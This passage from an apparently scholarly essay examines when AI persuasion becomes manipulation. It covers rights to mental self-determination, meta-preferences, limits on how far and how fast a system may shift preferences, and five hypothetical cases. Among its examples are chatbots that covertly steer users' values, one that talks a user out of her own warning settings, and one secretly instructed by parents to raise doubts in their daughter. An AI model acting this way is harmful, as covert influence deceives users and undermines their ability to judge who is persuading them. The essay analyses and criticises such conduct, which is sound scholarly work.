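Such a right needs limits, because every conversation changes minds a little. *Why Means Matter* separates direct interventions, which reach the brain without passing through the senses, from indirect ones, which people perceive and can usually resist. It recommends that the law treat the two differently. Ewen Cameron's electroshock was direct, but the recordings he played over and over were indirect, and so is everything a chatbot writes. A right that covered only direct interventions would therefore not protect chatbot users.

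In *Protecting Minds* (2026), Douglas makes a distinction that is more useful for AI. He argues for a right against some kinds of mental change brought about by processes that don't respond to reasons. Drugs given without consent are the clearest violation, but he also includes subliminal images and loot boxes, the randomised rewards in some computer games. A chatbot that wore users down with flattery might violate this right, while one that gave them good evidence probably would not.

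Legislators may not need to create a new right. Istace's *Protecting the mental realm* advises first finding out how far existing human rights law protects the mind, although it is mainly about devices that act on the brain. The philosopher Sophie Gibert goes further and argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. The courts that dealt with deprogramming and recruitment took a similar approach, relying on rights against confinement and fraud. But it is hard to say which of those rights a company violates if it secretly steers its users' values without telling them anything false.

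### Preferences about how one's preferences change

A right to mental self-determination protects people against changes they have not agreed to, but people sometimes want to change. For example, a man with racist instincts may wish he did not have them. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) calls such a preference about one's own preferences a meta-preference.

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) proposes that systems that choose what people see should learn how each user wants their tastes to develop. Banning all changes to users' preferences would be a mistake, because users often consent to such changes. For example, someone might ask a music service to help them learn to enjoy opera. Under this proposal, the European Commission's imaginary anti-smoking chatbot would first have to learn whether users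 wanted its hidden messages.

The difficulty is that a system can change meta-preferences too. Suppose that in January a user wants her chatbot to warn her whenever it tries to change her mind. Over the next few months it suggests that only insecure people need such warnings, and in June she turns them off. The chatbot is then respecting her current wishes, but only because it changed them. Klenk raises a similar possibility, that an AI could persuade its users that covert influence is legitimate. He does not think designers should then redefine manipulation to match.

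This is the problem of contaminated retrospective consent again. Asking what she wants her meta-preferences to be does not solve it, because the chatbot can influence that too. Asking what she would want if she were fully informed, free from pressure and given time to think is not enough either. *Recognising the importance of preference change* argues that choosing these conditions already depends on a meta-preference. For example, some people feel that their true wishes emerge in emotional moments, and would not want calm reflection to overrule them.

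Relying only on what she wanted in January, before the influence began, would protect her from this chatbot, but a rule that always favoured earlier wishes would prevent people from growing up. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines how hard it is to choose any standard for an AI's aims when a person's preferences may legitimately change.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) avoids choosing between the two dates by limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. If *d*ₜ measures how much the system has moved the person's preferences at step *t*, the rule can be written with two limits:

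- at every step, *d*ₜ ≤ *b*
- over the whole period, *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ ≤ *B*

Limits on both the rate of change and the total change are necessary. On a 100-point scale, a system limited to one point a week but with no overall limit could move someone 52 points in a year. If nobody can observe the person's preferences directly, researchers can compare the choices the person would make in a fixed situation.

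These limits require a baseline, since people also change without AI. In some settings the baseline might be a system that intervenes as little as possible, and in education it might be a human tutor. The limits also don't distinguish between good and bad reasons for changing. Someone who learns that her investment adviser is a fraud should stop trusting him at once, however large the shift. The limits would therefore work better as a trigger for investigation than as a definition of manipulation.

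Meta-preferences are most useful when the person stated them before the influence began and can revise them with access to other people and sources. They are much less useful when the only evidence for them comes from conversations with the system that is supposed to respect them.

### Six questions

The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that applied ethics often doesn't need a definition of manipulation. It may be more useful to find the feature that makes an influence look manipulative and ask whether that feature is a problem. In the disputes over deprogramming, recruitment and AI persuasion, people repeatedly disagreed about six such features, each of which can be put as a question.

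1. *Does the person have capacity?* The law presumes that adults do, and evidence against this has to be independent of the disputed belief. The mistake of treating an unwelcome choice as a symptom also occurs outside religion. When two economists described various sales practices as manipulative, a critic, Sarah Skwire, suggested that their main evidence was that customers had made choices the economists thought irrational.

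2. *Do they know who is influencing them and why?* David Molko did not know who his recruiters were. Participants in the Hong Kong experiment knew they were talking to a chatbot but not what it was trying to do. People need both pieces of information to judge how far to trust what they hear.

3. *Are the claims true?* This includes whether the persuader left out something important. A change of mind is no evidence of truth, since AI models moved people towards conspiracy theories about as easily as away from them. When the subject is a moral value, only the factual claims that support it can be checked in this way.

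4. *Can they leave?* A locked door is the clearest obstacle, but a threat to cut off money or contact also makes it hard to refuse. Chatbot users can normally close the program. It is harder for them if an employer requires it or they have come to depend on it for company.

5. *Who consented, and when?* The person's own informed agreement, given beforehand, counts for most. Someone else can consent for them only if they lack capacity or are a child. Approval afterwards may be a product of the intervention.

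6. *Would the rule be acceptable in the hands of someone with opposite beliefs?* Justice Gorsuch asked a version of this in *Chiles*, when he imagined Colorado's argument in the hands of a state that regarded homosexuality as an illness. The rule has to be stated without assuming which side is right. "Parents may deceive an adult child who has joined a harmful group" becomes "parents may deceive an adult child whose beliefs they think harmful", and devout parents could use that against a daughter who had become an atheist.

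The last question doesn't require treating doctors and quacks as equals. A rule that therapists must tell patients what well-run trials have found will favour some treatments over others, but people who disagree about the treatments could still accept the rule before they knew the results.

The answers do not add up to a score. Someone else may have to consent for a person who lacks capacity. Holding an adult with capacity captive is no more acceptable if everything the captors say is true.

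### Five cases

The table gives short answers for five imaginary cases. A volunteer uses a debunking chatbot. Parents secretly instruct a chatbot that their adult daughter uses. An AI therapist challenges a patient's delusion. A man authorises an AI in advance to argue him out of any extremist group he may join. A company steers all its users towards values it thinks better.

| | Volunteer | Daughter | Patient | Man with an advance request | Company's users |
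|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Presumed | Presumed | Uncertain | Presumed at both dates | Varies |
| Knows who and why | Yes | No | Yes, if told the aim | Yes, if reminded | No, unless told |
| Claims true | Can be checked | Perhaps | Sometimes hard to check | Depends on the group | Only facts can be checked |
| Can leave | Yes | Yes, but has no warning | Usually | Disputed | Yes, if there are alternatives |
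| Consent | Own, beforehand | Only the parents' | Own or a representative's | Own, perhaps years earlier | None, or general terms of use |
| Acceptable if reversed | Yes | No | Only with an independent diagnosis | Yes for arguing, no for overriding a refusal | No, if hidden |

If a chatbot tells a volunteer that it will argue against her belief in a conspiracy theory, and its claims are accurate, this is rational persuasion. Under the same rule, a believer could offer volunteers a chatbot that openly argued for the theory, and other people could then point out its errors. The case for calling the first chatbot's approach rational persuasion is weaker if the volunteer has only agreed to "chat with an AI", or if the chatbot produces claims faster than she can consider them. It would be stronger if the developers allowed the chatbot to concede when a theory turns out to be true.

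Suppose a daughter has joined a strict religious group and uses a chatbot on her parents' account. Her parents instruct it to raise doubts about the group whenever she mentions it, without revealing that they asked for this. She is an adult, and her membership does not show that she lacks capacity, so her parents cannot consent for her. This is manipulation even if every doubt is well founded, because she thinks she is getting an independent opinion and will give it more weight than she would give her parents' views. Her parents would easily recognise the wrong if the group's leader did the same to make her doubt them.

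The parents might reply that the conversations are gentle and that she can stop at any time. That makes their conduct far less serious than a kidnapping, but she cannot sensibly decide whether to stop without knowing who is behind the questions. An exit counsellor who arrives unannounced at least explains the visit before the argument starts. Her parents could do the same by telling her what they fear and offering her a chatbot they have openly set up to criticise the group.

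An emergency could change this conclusion. If the parents had good evidence that the group was about to poison its members, a deception that got her out in time might be justified. The evidence would have to be about the danger, not about how odd her beliefs seemed. Even then, calling the police would usually be better than using a chatbot to deceive her.

The patient believes his neighbours are spying on him and has signed up for AI therapy because he is frightened and cannot sleep. He has agreed to treatment for the fear, but not necessarily to having the belief challenged. A delusion does not prove that he lacks capacity. He may understand what therapy is and be able to decide whether to discuss the neighbours. If he wants to discuss them, the AI can ask what he has seen and what else might explain it. It should stay open to the possibility that somebody really is watching him.

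This would be therapy in the ordinary sense, provided the method is safe, which nobody has yet shown for AI. The rule behind it has to depend on a diagnosis that doctors reach on grounds other than the belief's unpopularity. Otherwise, a government could class its critics as deluded and use the same rule against them.

The case is undecided if he refuses to discuss the belief and doctors find that he lacks capacity. Recital 29 of the EU's AI Act allows a legal representative to consent, but doesn't settle what happens when the patient objects. There is a good argument for treating an illness that has taken away his ability to judge. That argument supports treatment by people who can assess him and stop if he gets worse, but not yet by a chatbot alone.

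A man who once belonged to a violent extremist group fears being drawn into another. He instructs an AI in advance to argue with him if that happens, even if he tells it to stop. He expects any new group to teach him not to listen to critics, as the "thought-terminating clichés" Lifton described did, so he wants to decide while he can still think clearly.

Psychiatry has a similar arrangement called a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract. A person with a condition such as bipolar disorder can set out, while well, the treatment they want during a future episode, including treatment they expect to refuse at the time. The second name comes from the Greek hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. *Ulysses looks back*, a 2026 case report by researchers at Ruhr University Bochum, describes the experience of using such a directive.

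The comparison is imperfect. Doctors can recognise mania by signs such as days without sleep, and can assess whether the patient has lost capacity. But the man's instruction takes effect because of what he has come to believe. He will probably still have capacity then, and an adult with capacity can normally withdraw consent. The AI would also have to decide which groups are extremist, and might mistake a peaceful protest movement for a dangerous one.

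Advance authorisation has limits, as the reversed case shows. A religious group could ask new members to instruct an AI to argue them back into the faith if they ever began to doubt. Few people would object if the AI raised the subject once and reminded the doubter of their earlier reasons, but most would object if it continued after the doubter told it to stop. The circumstances of signing also matter, as in the case of Wendy Helander, who signed a statement allowing others to remove her from her church by force. An advance request should count only if the person made it freely, away from anyone who wanted a particular result.

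The man's request therefore justifies the AI in starting the conversation, reminding him that he asked for it and presenting accurate evidence about the group. It is undecided whether the request also justifies making him wait, for instance a day, before he can cancel. A short delay would do him little harm if his new beliefs were sound, and it might help if a recruiter was pressuring him to cancel. But the AI would still be ignoring the present wishes of a competent adult, and it is hard to say in principle how long a delay would be acceptable.

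Suppose a company thinks people should care more about animals and trains its chatbot to move users gradually in that direction. If it doesn't tell them, this is manipulation. The users have not agreed to it, and accepting general terms of use that hardly anyone reads does not count as agreement. A rule that allowed this would also allow a rival company to make its users care less about animals. The company may be right, but because it is judging its own values, it is poorly placed to notice if it is wrong. The effect on each person may be small, but the chatbot would push millions of people in the same direction.

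A chatbot will influence people's values whatever the company does, but this does not justify aiming to convert them. The company could object that since it cannot build a neutral chatbot, it may as well choose the best values available. Defenders of "nudges", small changes in how people see their options, have made a similar argument. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, so it may as well be the fruit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a passenger on a crowded underground train. He is bound to bump into people, but that doesn't entitle him to push a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

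An open version is harder to judge. The company could publish the chatbot's values, have it explain opposing views fairly, and never reward it for changing anyone's mind. Users' values would probably still drift towards the chatbot's. Setting a limit on this drift would require knowing how their values would have developed without the chatbot, and if nearly everyone uses one, there may be no non-users to compare them with. It is undecided whether publishing the values is enough, particularly if the main alternatives have similar values.

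### Where the accounts disagree

The four accounts give different results for several of these cases.

| Is it manipulation? | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Causing mistakes (Noggle) | Indifference to reasons (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | No | No | No, if the claims are sound | Possibly, if the model is told only to win |
| Daughter | Yes | Probably not | Yes, about the source | Depends on the parents' motives |
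| Patient | No, if he knows the aim | Mostly not | No, if the belief is false | Possibly, when it only soothes him |
| Man with an advance request | No, if reminded | No | Possibly, if it wears him down | Not if it presents real reasons |
| Company's users, if not told | Yes | Depends on the method | Yes, about the chatbot's neutrality | Yes, if it selects messages by their effect |

The disagreement matters most in the daughter's case. If her parents choose every point carefully because they want her to see good reasons for leaving, the messages would largely pass Klenk's test. The chatbot also does not bypass her reason, since it gives her evidence to consider. Noggle's account applies only because she wrongly believes the chatbot is impartial. The hidden-influence account identifies the problem most directly, which is a good reason to keep asking who is behind a message, even if manipulation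 involves more than secrecy.

The accounts also disagree about the volunteer, but here Klenk's is the stricter one. Nothing is hidden from her, but the researchers who designed the first debunking dialogues told the model to persuade people as effectively as possible. That instruction is a concern under Klenk's account, but not under the hidden-influence account once she knows about it. Developers could meet his concern with little loss of effect, because a model that offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade still changed people's minds.

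A better definition would not settle the undecided cases. Even if an AI were open with the deluded patient and gave the man with an advance request only good evidence, it would still be unclear whether the AI should continue after they refused. That depends on when someone else's judgment, or the person's own earlier judgment, should override their present refusal. The company's open chatbot also raises a question about power, because users who know about its influence and don't object to it may still not want one firm to have so much influence.
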